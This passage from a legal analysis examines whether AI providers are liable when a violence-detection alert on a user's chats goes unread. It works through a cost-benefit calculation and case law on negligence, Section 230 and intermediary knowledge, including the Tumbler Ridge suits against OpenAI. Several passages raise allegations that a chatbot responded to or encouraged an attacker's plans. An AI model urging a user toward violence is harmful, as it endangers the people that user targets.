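The formula can be applied separately to four of a provider's decisions: whether to monitor for violence at all, where to set the detector's threshold, whether to investigate a flag, and how to respond to a user who still looks dangerous after an investigation. A detector's low precision can be a good defence of one of these decisions but not of another.

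### What it is worth to open an alert

The assumed provider has 100 million monthly users, and its detector flags 90 of the 100 planners along with about 100,000 innocent people. To apply the formula, suppose also that:

- 1 planner in 100 goes on to attack
- a police report averts 30% of the attacks that would otherwise happen
- an attack causes a loss of $50 million, a little under four deaths at the roughly $13 million that US transport regulators have recently used as the value of a statistical life
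- a review costs $20, or about half an hour of a trained person's time, and keeps 80% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

All of these are assumptions, like the detector's error rates.

Reporting an actual planner is worth 1% × 30% × $50 million, or $150,000. A raw flag has a 0.09% chance of pointing to a planner, so a report based on it is worth about $135. That is unlikely to cover an hour or two of police time, let alone the harm to the person reported, who is almost certainly innocent.

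After review, 72 planners and 2,000 innocent users remain. Each remaining user has about a 3.5% chance of being a planner, so a report is worth about $5,200 on average. Reporting the 72 planners is worth $10.8 million, and reviewing every flag costs about $2 million a month. The difference is about $4,200 for each of the 2,072 reports. Reviewing every flag is therefore worthwhile if each report costs less than that, including police time and harm to innocent users.

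The table compares three policies on the further assumption that a report costs $1,000.

| Monthly policy | Planners reported | Innocent users reported | Value of attacks averted | Cost of reviews and reports | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every flag | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Report every flag unread | 90 | 100,000 | $13.5 million | $100.1 million | −$86.6 million |
| Review every flag, then report | 72 | 2,000 | $10.8 million | $4.1 million | $6.7 million |

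Low precision can therefore excuse a provider for not reporting a raw flag, but not for failing to review it. The provider's lawyers could tell the jury that 99.9% of its alerts were false. That would fully answer the charge that it should have sent the police to the gunman's door based on the alert alone, but it would not explain why nobody opened the alert. On these figures, opening an alert costs about $41, including the 2% chance that it leads to a $1,000 report, and is worth about $108.

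Reading 100,000 alerts a month would take about 300 full-time reviewers, a serious burden for a small company, but the provider could start with the accounts that trigger the most alerts. On the figures assumed earlier for repeated alerts, 45 planners and 1,000 innocent users would each trigger ten or more in a month. Reading only those accounts would cost about $21,000. If the reviewers recognised 80% of the planners, the reports would be worth $5.4 million before their own costs. A company that could not afford to read every alert would still have to explain why it had not read the alerts from those accounts.

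### Monitoring, thresholds and responses

The $6.7 million in the table leaves out the cost of running the detector and the loss of privacy for everyone it scans. It comes to about seven cents a month for each of 100 million users. If scanning cost more than that, including what people would pay not to have software read their conversations, a careful company could choose not to look for violence at all. Many providers already scan for other purposes, so the extra cost may be small. Even so, the survivors would find it much easier to challenge a provider for neglecting an alert than for having no detector.

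Whether reasonable care requires a lower threshold depends on how the extra planners it catches compare with the extra false flags it produces. Applied to the assumed population, the lower threshold of the hacking probe that Reflection AI tested would catch 14 more planners than the higher one, worth about $1.7 million after review. It would also flag about 4.5 million more innocent people, and reading those flags would cost $89 million, so negligence law would not require the lower threshold.

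Even at the probe's higher threshold, reading 980,000 false flags would cost about $20 million, twice the value of the planners found. A provider with a detector this noisy would need a stricter threshold or a cheap automated check before human review. If the provider chose a loose threshold and then argued in court that it had too many alerts to read, the survivors could reply that it had caused the problem itself. The provider's best defense would be that it set the threshold for another purpose, such as blocking responses, where a mistake does little harm.

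Responses also differ in value. If closing an account averts 2% of attacks, each closure is worth about $350 after review and $9 before it. An innocent user can appeal or switch to a competitor, so a provider may reasonably close accounts on weaker evidence than it would need for a police report. But closure does little to stop a determined person, who can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. It can also leave the provider unable to see what the user is planning.

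### How fragile the calculation is

Nobody knows what share of people who discuss a plan with a chatbot would carry it out. The next table changes only the assumed share.

| Share of planners who attack | Value of reporting a raw flag | Value of reporting a reviewed flag | Highest cost per report at which reviewing everything pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1,350 | $52,000 | $51,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $135 | $5,200 | $4,200 |
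| 1 in 1,000 | $13 | $520 | None |

If only one planner in 1,000 attacks, reading every alert loses money even if reports cost nothing. It breaks even when about one in 540 attacks. An expert witness could defend a rate above or below that, so this kind of calculation will seldom settle a case.

The inputs also depend on one another. The police would receive 2,072 reports a month, of which fewer than one would concern someone who was going to attack. Officers who kept visiting harmless people might stop taking the reports seriously, which would lower the 30% success rate. But reading only the accounts with the most alerts remains worthwhile under almost any of these assumptions, because it costs little.

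Doing this calculation in advance would also be risky for a provider. In experiments the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish companies that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save and then decided against it. Many people find such a calculation callous, although the formula appears to require it.

### Custom in the industry

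Courts usually decide what reasonable care requires by looking at what others in the same business do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following them is weaker evidence of care because, as Hand explained in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a whole industry may be too slow to adopt available precautions.

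In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day, but the tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and the masters' own sets were out of order. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what is required.

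Aidan Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, apply this to AI, arguing that because American courts ask what is reasonable and not merely what is common, voluntary standards such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency, NIST, may already carry legal weight. But a general framework for managing risk gives a jury little help in deciding how many violence alerts a company should read. The companies' own practices are more specific, but the companies set those practices themselves. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to NPR that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them. Under *Hooper*, courts can at least find that an industry's practices fall short of reasonable care.

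Hand stressed that a good radio set was cheap and reasonably reliable. A misuse detector is not reliable, so *Hooper* supports a duty to read alerts more strongly than it supports a duty to install a particular detector. The evening broadcast in *Hooper* predicted winds "fresh to strong" and gave little hint of a gale that at one point reached 56 miles an hour, but Hand still thought that prudent masters would have taken shelter after hearing it. A weak warning was enough because sheltering for a night was a small burden, and opening an alert is a smaller one.

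### A company's own rules

The survivors would also ask for the provider's internal rules. If these required reviewers to read violence alerts within a day, and nobody read this one for a month, the jury would probably hear about it. But a company's rules do not set the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), a woman slipped on a wet floor, and the trial judge told the jury that the shop's safety manual tended to show what Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, because the test is objective and a company may require more of its staff than the law does. Treating the manual as the legal minimum would also give the company a reason to lower its own standards.

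Under the same principle, OpenAI cannot defend the Tumbler Ridge decision just by showing that it followed its rules. At the time, its threshold for telling the police was credible and imminent planning. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that the company's investigators found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". That allegation could be true even if OpenAI followed its rules, since a threat can be credible without being imminent. The jury would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to require imminence.

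The Hand formula has no separate term for imminence. A plan for next year is more likely to be abandoned than a plan for tomorrow, which lowers the probability of harm (P), but a report is also more useful because the police have more time to act. Requiring imminence reduces the number of innocent people a company reports, but OpenAI would have to show that this benefit outweighs the harm from attacks the rule would miss.

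According to CP24 (2026), OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that the police would have learned of the account if the steps the company took after the shooting had already been in place. That statement may matter to causation.

### Professional judgment

A reviewer who reads a threat has to predict what a stranger will do, and even trained people do this badly. In a 1993 study in a psychiatric emergency department, Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner followed patients whom clinicians expected to become violent, along with similar patients who had raised no such concern. Over six months, 53% of the first group and 36% of the comparison group were violent. A 2012 review by Seena Fazel and colleagues covered structured risk-assessment tools in 73 samples. In the typical sample, 41% of the people the tools rated as moderate or high risk went on to commit a violent offence. Both studies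 concerned groups in which violence is common. Violence is much less common among chatbot users, and a reviewer has only a transcript to go on.

The law allows for this difficulty, as *Tarasoff* did for therapists, and English law has gone further. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), professionals are generally not negligent if a responsible body of their peers would have done the same, although since *Bolitho* (1997) a judge can reject peer opinion that has no logical basis. To apply that test to reviewers, an English court would first have to find a profession with recognised practices, and reviewing chatbot conversations is hardly one yet.

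Until it does, a jury is likely to examine how the company reached its decision, including whether the reviewer read the whole conversation or an extract, whether anyone trained in threat assessment saw it, and whether someone wrote down the reasons. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that the investigators and lawyers who handle referrals report to him, and that they consult experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The newer Tumbler Ridge complaints allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Kwon calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part.

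The dispute bears on breach. OpenAI can ask the jury for the latitude that the law gives professionals if trained investigators weighed the danger and decided against calling the police, but not if public-relations staff overruled them. The formula compares the victims' risk with the real burden of a precaution, and a jury would probably not count a company's wish to avoid bad publicity as part of that burden.

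Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, the plaintiff should reach the jury without further evidence of breach, such as proof of what careful reviewers do. That could help the survivors if the chatbot had urged the gunman on. It would not help a claim based only on the unopened alert, because failing to open an alert does not resemble an intentional tort or a crime.

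### How long the alert was there

Cases about slippery floors offer the closest guide to an alert that nobody opened. A shop is generally liable for a spill it did not cause only if it knew or should have known about it, and the usual evidence that it should have known is how long the spill had been there. In *Anjou v. Boston Elevated Railway* (1911), a woman slipped on a banana peel on a station platform. The peel was black, dry and trampled flat, so the Massachusetts court allowed the inference that employees had had time to find it. A fresh yellow peel would have suggested that someone had just dropped it.

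In *Ortega v. Kmart Corp.* (2001), a customer slipped on a puddle of milk and could not show how long it had been on the floor. The California Supreme Court held that he could rely on evidence that the shop had not inspected the aisle within a reasonable time, so the shop could not benefit from uncertainty that its own failure to inspect had created.

Because an alert is timestamped, jurors can measure how long the provider took to respond. The alert on the gunman's account had waited a month, a long time for a warning of possible violence, and the provider's logs would show how quickly it handled others. If he had attacked twenty minutes after the alert, the survivors would have no case that the provider responded too slowly. Jurors would have more trouble with an alert three days old, because how quickly the provider should have handled it depends on how many alerts there were and whether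 anything marked this one as urgent.

Some states relax the notice requirement when the way a business operates regularly creates hazards. In *Jasko v. F.W. Woolworth Co.* (1972), a shop sold slices of pizza on waxed paper to customers who ate them standing up, and pieces often fell on the floor. A woman slipped on one, and the Colorado Supreme Court did not require her to prove that the shop had notice of that piece. The survivors could compare the provider's alert queue to that floor, since the provider knew that some alerts were true without knowing which.

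The comparison is limited because inspecting an aisle invades nobody's privacy, and a spill is obvious once an employee looks at it. Shops also owe their duty to people they invite in, whereas the survivors were never the provider's customers. The cases can help a court decide how often a provider should check for misuse, but only after the court has found that the provider had a duty to check.

### Judging the alert after the attack

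By the time of the trial, everyone will know that this alert was true. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave people the same facts about a city that could pay an operator to watch a drawbridge during the winter in case of a flood. Some participants decided in advance whether the city should pay. Others learned that it had not paid and that a flood had followed, and decided whether it had been negligent. In the first group, 24% thought the precaution was worth its cost, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent. Telling participants to resist hindsight made no significant difference.

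Susan and Gary LaBine found the same effect in 1996 with a case much like *Tarasoff*. They described a therapist's treatment of a potentially dangerous patient and varied only the ending. People who read that the patient had become violent thought the violence more foreseeable, and the therapist more negligent, than those who read that he had not. Judges may do better on some questions. Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich reported in 2011 that when judges ruled on whether police had good grounds for a search, they were not much influenced by whether it had found anything. But juries usually decide breach in American negligence cases.

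Detectors make hindsight bias worse, because jurors see one alert and not the 1,100 false ones for every true one. A provider could respond with a blind test. It could mix the gunman's conversations with others from the same queue, remove the names, and ask experienced reviewers who do not know about the shooting which users they would report. If few of them picked him out, that would be strong evidence that the provider was not careless to miss him, and if most did, it would be strong evidence for the survivors. Hand had similar evidence in *Hooper*, where four other tows had put into shelter after receiving a forecast, and he valued it as "the opinion of impartial experts, formed in the very circumstances". A blind test would show innocent people's conversations to outsiders, so a court would have to insist on anonymity.

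### Proving that a report would have prevented the harm

Even if the survivors prove breach, they must still show that they would probably have escaped injury if the provider had taken care. In *Hooper*, the master of one tug testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received the forecast. The other master said the same, but Hand gave his answer less weight because the lawyer's question had called the forecast a "storm warning". Witnesses in the survivors' case would face the same kind of question, and a reviewer who regrets missing the gunman may be no more reliable.

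The causal chain is also longer than it was for the tugs. Someone had to read the alert, recognise the danger and persuade the company to report it, and then the police had to find the man and stop him. On the assumed figures, a reviewer recognises 80% of planners and a report averts 30% of attacks, so opening the alert would have prevented the attack 24% of the time, well short of the 50% that a plaintiff has to exceed. If each case really had a 24% chance, every survivor would lose, even though the company should have opened its alerts under the Hand formula.

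That 24% is an average, so evidence about the particular attacker can determine whether a case succeeds. An attacker who still needed to buy a gun might have been almost certain to be stopped, while one who already had several might not have been stopped.

Some states soften the rule for patients. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving lung cancer from 39% to 25%, and the Washington Supreme Court let his family's claim go to a jury. Courts have mostly kept this "loss of chance" doctrine within medicine. In *Hardy v. Southwestern Bell* (1996), a man could not get through to the emergency number while his wife was having a heart attack, because calls for concert tickets had jammed the lines. The Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine to his claim against the telephone company. The House of Lords rejected loss of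 chance even for a late cancer diagnosis in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

California law offers plaintiffs another way to address the problem of proving causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them, partly because a lifeguard would also have witnessed the drownings. Survivors suing an AI provider could argue that a provider that fails to review conversations also deprives them of evidence. This argument is weak if the conversations still exist, because experts can read them, but stronger if the provider has deleted the text and kept only the detector's score.

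In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI's letter to the minister helps the plaintiffs prove the early links in causation, because the company has said that different criteria would have led to a report. It is harder to say what the police would have done with that report. The province's central claim is that one call could have prevented the harm (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*), but it will have to prove that a call probably would have prevented it.

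Police had visited the attacker several times over her mental health and had at times taken her into custody for assessment, according to Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026). They had also seized guns from the family home and returned them after a successful court petition. OpenAI can argue that another call to police would have changed little. The plaintiffs can answer that messages about gun violence would have given officers new information about someone they already had reason to worry about, and perhaps grounds to remove the guns again. But police said they had never seized the two firearms they believe she used (Global News, 2026), so the plaintiffs would need to show that a search would have found them.

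Much of this evidence would have to come from officers in British Columbia, and Weichel reports OpenAI's argument that a court there could compel it more easily. A report in June 2025 would have reached the police eight months before the attack, perhaps before there was a definite plan for them to find. If OpenAI had detected the second account, it might have had a later and clearer warning, but to rely on that, the plaintiffs would have to prove that a careful company would have connected the account to the one OpenAI had banned.

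## How knowledge affects the liability of platforms and other intermediaries

Even if the survivors could prove duty, breach and causation, the provider could argue that a special rule protects it. Internet companies are intermediaries, meaning they carry, host or enable what other people do. For more than thirty years, courts and legislatures have been deciding how much an intermediary must know about a user's wrongdoing before it becomes liable. Their answers differ for defamation, copyright, trademarks, terrorism and sex trafficking.

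### Why moderation once increased liability

American defamation law treats publishers more strictly than distributors. A newspaper is responsible for the letters it prints, while a bookshop is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamation. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the makers of a broadcasting gossip database sued CompuServe, an early online service, after a rival newsletter on the service called their project a scam. An outside firm managed the section that carried the newsletter, and CompuServe had no chance to read it before subscribers did. A federal judge in New York compared CompuServe to a library and ruled in its favour because it neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements.

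Prodigy, a competitor, promoted itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive language, and volunteers who could delete posts. In October 1994, an anonymous user wrote on its financial board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state judge held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to control what appeared, even though it received about 60,000 messages a day and said it could not review them all. (The brokerage's founders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

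After these two decisions, a service that looked for bad content risked liability for whatever it missed, but one that never looked was safe until someone told it about a problem. An AI provider that scans conversations for violence would have been in Prodigy's position.

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act. Its main provision bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The law makes exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some sex-trafficking claims.

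The courts soon made knowledge irrelevant to claims that Section 230 covers, so a platform that reads a defamatory post and leaves it up has the same protection as one that never saw it. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that mocked the attack, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats. He repeatedly asked the company to remove the posts and sued it for negligence over the delay. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred his claim despite his complaints, because liability upon notice would force a service to investigate every complaint immediately and encourage it to delete too much.

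### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's words

Section 230 protects a service only from claims about someone else's information. A company loses that protection if it is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". To decide this, many courts ask whether the company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains how that test might apply to a chatbot.

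Those who favour protection say that a model responds to a user's prompt by drawing on text that other people wrote, much as a search engine does. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that a Google result wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. Google's software had changed the spacing and font of text taken from elsewhere, but a federal appeals court held that Google did not lose protection because of this automated editing. Two trial courts have also protected search engines' automatic suggestions.

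The argument against Section 230 protection for chatbots is that they compose new sentences and sometimes invent facts. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website that sold confidential telephone records lost its protection because it had paid researchers to obtain them. A company whose model drafts a plan has arguably contributed more to the content than that website did. At a 2023 hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI chatbots, GZERO Media reported, but remarks at a hearing are not binding.

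The Congressional Research Service quotes scholars who place AI products on a spectrum from retrieval to creation. On that view, Section 230 could cover some replies in a conversation and not others. It might cover a reply that gave the gunman his former workplace's opening hours, copied from the company's website, but it would be much less likely to cover an original passage that encouraged him to take revenge.

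The nearest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, described in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). Investors who lost money after seeing scam advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text from the scammers' instructions. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect that degree of participation. On the same day, he dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, in which the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' own advertisements.

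*Bouck* is also relevant to an alert that no one has opened. Meta said that software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen automated review and could not claim ignorance just because it had left the first check to "some software program". The Technology & Marketing Law Blog criticizes his treatment of the hard question of when a machine "knows" something as superficial. The comparison with a misuse alert is also imperfect, because Seeborg thought even a cursory look at the advertisement would have aroused suspicion, whereas most conversations flagged for violence are innocent.

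On negligence, Seeborg held that the investors did not need a special relationship with Meta, because they alleged that it had done more than stand by. Survivors suing an AI provider would make the same argument if the model had helped the gunman. But *Bouck* is a trial court ruling on unproven allegations, and Seeborg dismissed the case in June because federal securities law barred the state-law claims.

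AI companies have seldom asked a court to decide whether Section 230 protects them. Tran (2026) argues in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that they have reason to avoid the question because an adverse ruling could also weaken their claim that a chatbot's output is protected speech. When the activist Robert Starbuck sued Google for defamation over false statements about him, Google argued that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication or malice. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams rejected those arguments at the pleading stage and did not have to consider Section 230. Quinn Emanuel's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) describes other chatbot cases that courts handled under ordinary negligence, product liability or defamation law.

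OpenAI invoked Section 230 in November 2025 against a family that blames ChatGPT for their teenage son's suicide, according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson reported in a July 2026 notice about its lawyers' article on Section 230 that judges are increasingly reluctant to apply the statute to AI claims at the motion-to-dismiss stage. No appeals court has decided whether the statute covers text that a chatbot writes.

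### Claims about the user's own messages

The survivors could argue, without relying on anything the model wrote, that the provider received the gunman's messages and should have called the police. The gunman clearly provided those messages, so Section 230 would apply if the claim treated the provider as the publisher of the messages.

*Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) suggests that Section 230 would not bar a claim against an AI provider for failing to alert the police. A woman with a profile on a networking site for models alleged that two men used the site to find her, lured her to a fake audition, drugged her and raped her. She said that the site's owner already knew the men were doing this to other women. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar her claim for failure to warn, because the company could have warned her without removing or changing any post. An AI provider could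 likewise call the police without changing a conversation.

Section 230 is a better defence against the argument that the provider should have closed the gunman's account. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), which concerned Hamas's use of Facebook, the Second Circuit treated decisions about who may use a platform as part of publishing. The survivors could answer that an AI provider does not publish the gunman's messages, because it shows a private conversation only to the user.

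In many platform cases, the user's content reached the victim, whereas the gunman's messages never reached the people he shot. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* describes a court rejecting claims that included negligence and failure to warn, on the ground that a man had created the content himself and the companies had merely let it reach the victim.

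Claims over a broken promise can also fall outside Section 230. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the makers of an anonymous messaging app had promised to reveal the identities of bullies, and a teenager who received abusive messages killed himself. The Ninth Circuit allowed his family's misrepresentation claims to proceed, but not their design defect claims. Section 230 may therefore not protect a provider that promises to report credible threats and fails to do so.

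A provider whose Section 230 defence is rejected early in a case can no longer count on an immediate appeal in the federal courts of the Ninth Circuit, which include those in California. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, reports that the court refused to hear such an appeal in *California v. Meta*. She thinks this will expose services of every size to long and costly lawsuits. Survivors could get the provider's records before an appeals court considers the defence.

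A plaintiff who defeats a Section 230 defence can still lose on causation. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) describes suits over the 2022 attack in which a gunman who believed a racist conspiracy theory killed ten people. The victims and their families said that social media companies had designed addictive products that radicalised him. New York's highest court dismissed the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230. It dismissed those against Meta, Google, Reddit and related companies because the gunman's decision to kill was so extraordinary that it broke the causal chain.

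An AI provider would cite the second part of that ruling. But the plaintiffs in the Buffalo cases complained about how the platforms were designed, not about a warning that staff had ignored, and the court limited its conclusion to the case's unusual facts. A company whose reviewer had read a plan for an attack would have difficulty calling the attack unforeseeable. A company would have a stronger argument if nobody had opened the alert.

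Congress could also limit this liability by statute. In March 2026, the White House recommended that states not hold AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". A federal law in those terms might defeat the survivors' claim regardless of what the provider knew. Tran points out that a court would still have to distinguish a flaw in the product from a user's conduct.

### Copyright and trademark cases

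Courts have developed their most detailed tests of an intermediary's knowledge in intellectual property law, because Section 230 does not cover it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created a safe harbour, which protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. A service that stores users' files loses this protection if it does not promptly remove material once it actually knows the material is infringing or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent (known as "red flag" knowledge).

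In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the media company Viacom sought $1 billion over about 79,000 clips. YouTube employees had estimated that 75–80% of all streams contained copyrighted material, and one founder's report had listed well-known programmes available on the site. The trial judge ruled for YouTube because general awareness of infringement was not enough. The Second Circuit agreed that knowledge had to concern particular clips, since a company can't promptly remove something it has not identified. But it sent the case back because a jury might find that YouTube had known of some of the clips.

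The Second Circuit also distinguished the two kinds of knowledge. Actual knowledge means the company itself believed a particular clip was infringing. Red-flag knowledge means it was aware of facts that "would have made the specific infringement 'objectively' obvious to a reasonable person". Shades of Gray Law's *Name That MP3Tune* calls this the first meaningful distinction any court had drawn between the two. Like "reason to know", red-flag knowledge involves no duty to investigate.

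Under the statute's express terms, the safe harbour does not depend on monitoring. CDT (2011), a digital-rights organisation that supported YouTube in the case, argued that a test of general knowledge would undermine this rule and lead services to remove lawful material. In 2013, the trial judge ruled for YouTube again because Viacom could not show which particular clips YouTube had known about. The companies settled in 2014.

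The same court had already applied a similar rule to trademarks in *Tiffany v. eBay*, where it required contemporary knowledge of particular listings. Tiffany had strong evidence that eBay knew about counterfeiting in general. In a survey of "Tiffany" silver it had bought on eBay, Tiffany found that about three quarters of the pieces were counterfeit. The trial judge criticised the survey's method but still found that a significant portion of the silver on the site was fake, and that eBay knew counterfeits were a problem.

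Trademark law makes a company liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing. In *Tiffany v. eBay*, the Second Circuit held that this means an identifiable seller, because most of eBay's sellers might be honest. It added that a service with reason to suspect infringement may not deliberately avoid learning of particular transactions, which would be wilful blindness. eBay had not been wilfully blind. It spent up to $20 million a year on protecting buyers, ran software that searched for suspicious listings, and promptly removed listings that Tiffany reported.

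A misuse flag points to one account, which gives the survivors something Tiffany lacked, but it doesn't make that user's guilt obvious. Viacom could have shown a jury an episode of one of its programmes on YouTube and proved that it owned the copyright, whereas the flag in the survivors' case had about one chance in 1,100 of being right.

### Aiding and abetting

In US copyright law, knowing that a particular customer is infringing is no longer enough to make a service provider liable. Cox Communications, an American internet service provider, received repeated notices that certain subscribers were illegally sharing music. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony* (2026), Cox's policy was not to close an account before its thirteenth notice. In two years it closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for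 unpaid bills. A jury ordered it to pay Sony and other music companies $1 billion for infringing 10,017 works.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment in March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion in *Cox v. Sony* holds that a company does not become liable for copyright infringement by "merely providing a service to the general public with knowledge" that some people will use it to infringe. Contributory liability requires intent, which a plaintiff can prove only if the company "induced the infringement or the provided service is tailored to that infringement". Cox had done neither, because it did not promote infringement and its internet service had many lawful uses. The notices Cox received also identified connections rather than people, since everyone in a household, library or college dormitory may share one internet address.

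Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but objected to limiting liability to two theories. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a possible basis for liability. In her example, a person who hands over a gun knowing with certainty that the recipient will shoot someone could be liable even without wanting the shooting. She thought Cox's "mere indifference" was not enough.

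Much of this reasoning came from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). On New Year's Day 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that the Islamic State used their platforms and had not done enough to stop it.

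The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It accepted the allegation that they knew in general that the group used their platforms, but held that aiding and abetting requires conscious, culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had offered the same service to everyone, and the family described almost no connection between the platforms and this attack. Failing to remove the group was inaction, which creates liability only where the law imposes a duty to act, and the family had identified no duty to remove users who were breaking the law. The Court left room for liability in other cases, such as when a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something unusually dangerous.

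In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court applied similar reasoning to gun manufacturers. Mexico alleged that the manufacturers knew some dealers supplied drug cartels and kept selling through those dealers. The Court held that knowing of dealers' crimes and failing to prevent them did not amount to aiding and abetting.

These decisions are serious obstacles to the aiding-and-abetting claims in the Tumbler Ridge cases, although California law will matter more than federal decisions about other statutes. The plaintiffs have a stronger case than the victims in Istanbul because they allege that OpenAI's staff had read one attacker's conversations and that ChatGPT had responded to her plans. If they can prove that the model encouraged her, they can argue that OpenAI did more than ignore her.

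The same decisions give much less guidance on negligence. Courts require something close to shared purpose for aiding and abetting because the defendant is held liable for another person's wrong. A negligence claim is about the company's own carelessness, and the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty. *Taamneh* helps the provider on the question of duty, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether any state's law might impose one.

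### Sex trafficking and "should have known"

One federal law lets trafficking victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that the person "knew or should have known" had engaged in trafficking. Victims have used this law to sue hotels. In *M.A. v. Wyndham Hotels* (2019), a woman said that staff at several hotels had seen cash payments, refusals of housekeeping and signs of her physical deterioration. A federal judge in Ohio let the case proceed without evidence that the hotel companies actually knew of the trafficking.

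Section 230 makes these civil claims harder to bring against websites. Its 2018 exception lets victims bring them against online services only "if the conduct underlying the claim" violates the federal criminal law against sex trafficking. In *Doe v. Reddit* (2022), women and parents sued Reddit, a discussion site, over sexual images of children that users had posted. One plaintiff said a former boyfriend posted images taken when she was 16 and reposted them after moderators deleted them.

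The dispute was over whose conduct had to be criminal. The plaintiffs said it was enough that users had committed the crime and that Reddit had benefited when it should have known. The Ninth Circuit held that the words referred to the website's own conduct, so the plaintiffs had to show that Reddit had knowingly assisted, supported or facilitated trafficking. They had alleged only that Reddit made money from advertising and did too little to remove the images. A website is therefore not liable for failing to notice trafficking in its posts, even though a hotel can be liable for trafficking that it should have noticed in its rooms.

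An AI provider might argue for the website's rule, since most of its evidence is what users type. But if the claim concerned images its own model generated, the provider would first have to show that Section 230 applied.

### European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 combines a safe harbour with duties to act. It protects several kinds of intermediary, including hosting services, which store information at a user's request. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for illegal content if it has no actual knowledge of it. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of "facts or circumstances from which the illegal activity or illegal content is apparent". Once it has knowledge or awareness, it keeps its protection only if it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it. Losing protection does not by itself make the service liable, because a claimant must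 still prove a wrong under national law.

Article 7 addresses the problem in *Stratton Oakmont* by providing that a service does not lose protection solely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content in good faith and with care. But it does not excuse a service that finds something illegal and ignores it. Under Article 8, governments may not impose a general duty to monitor everything users store or send, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity.

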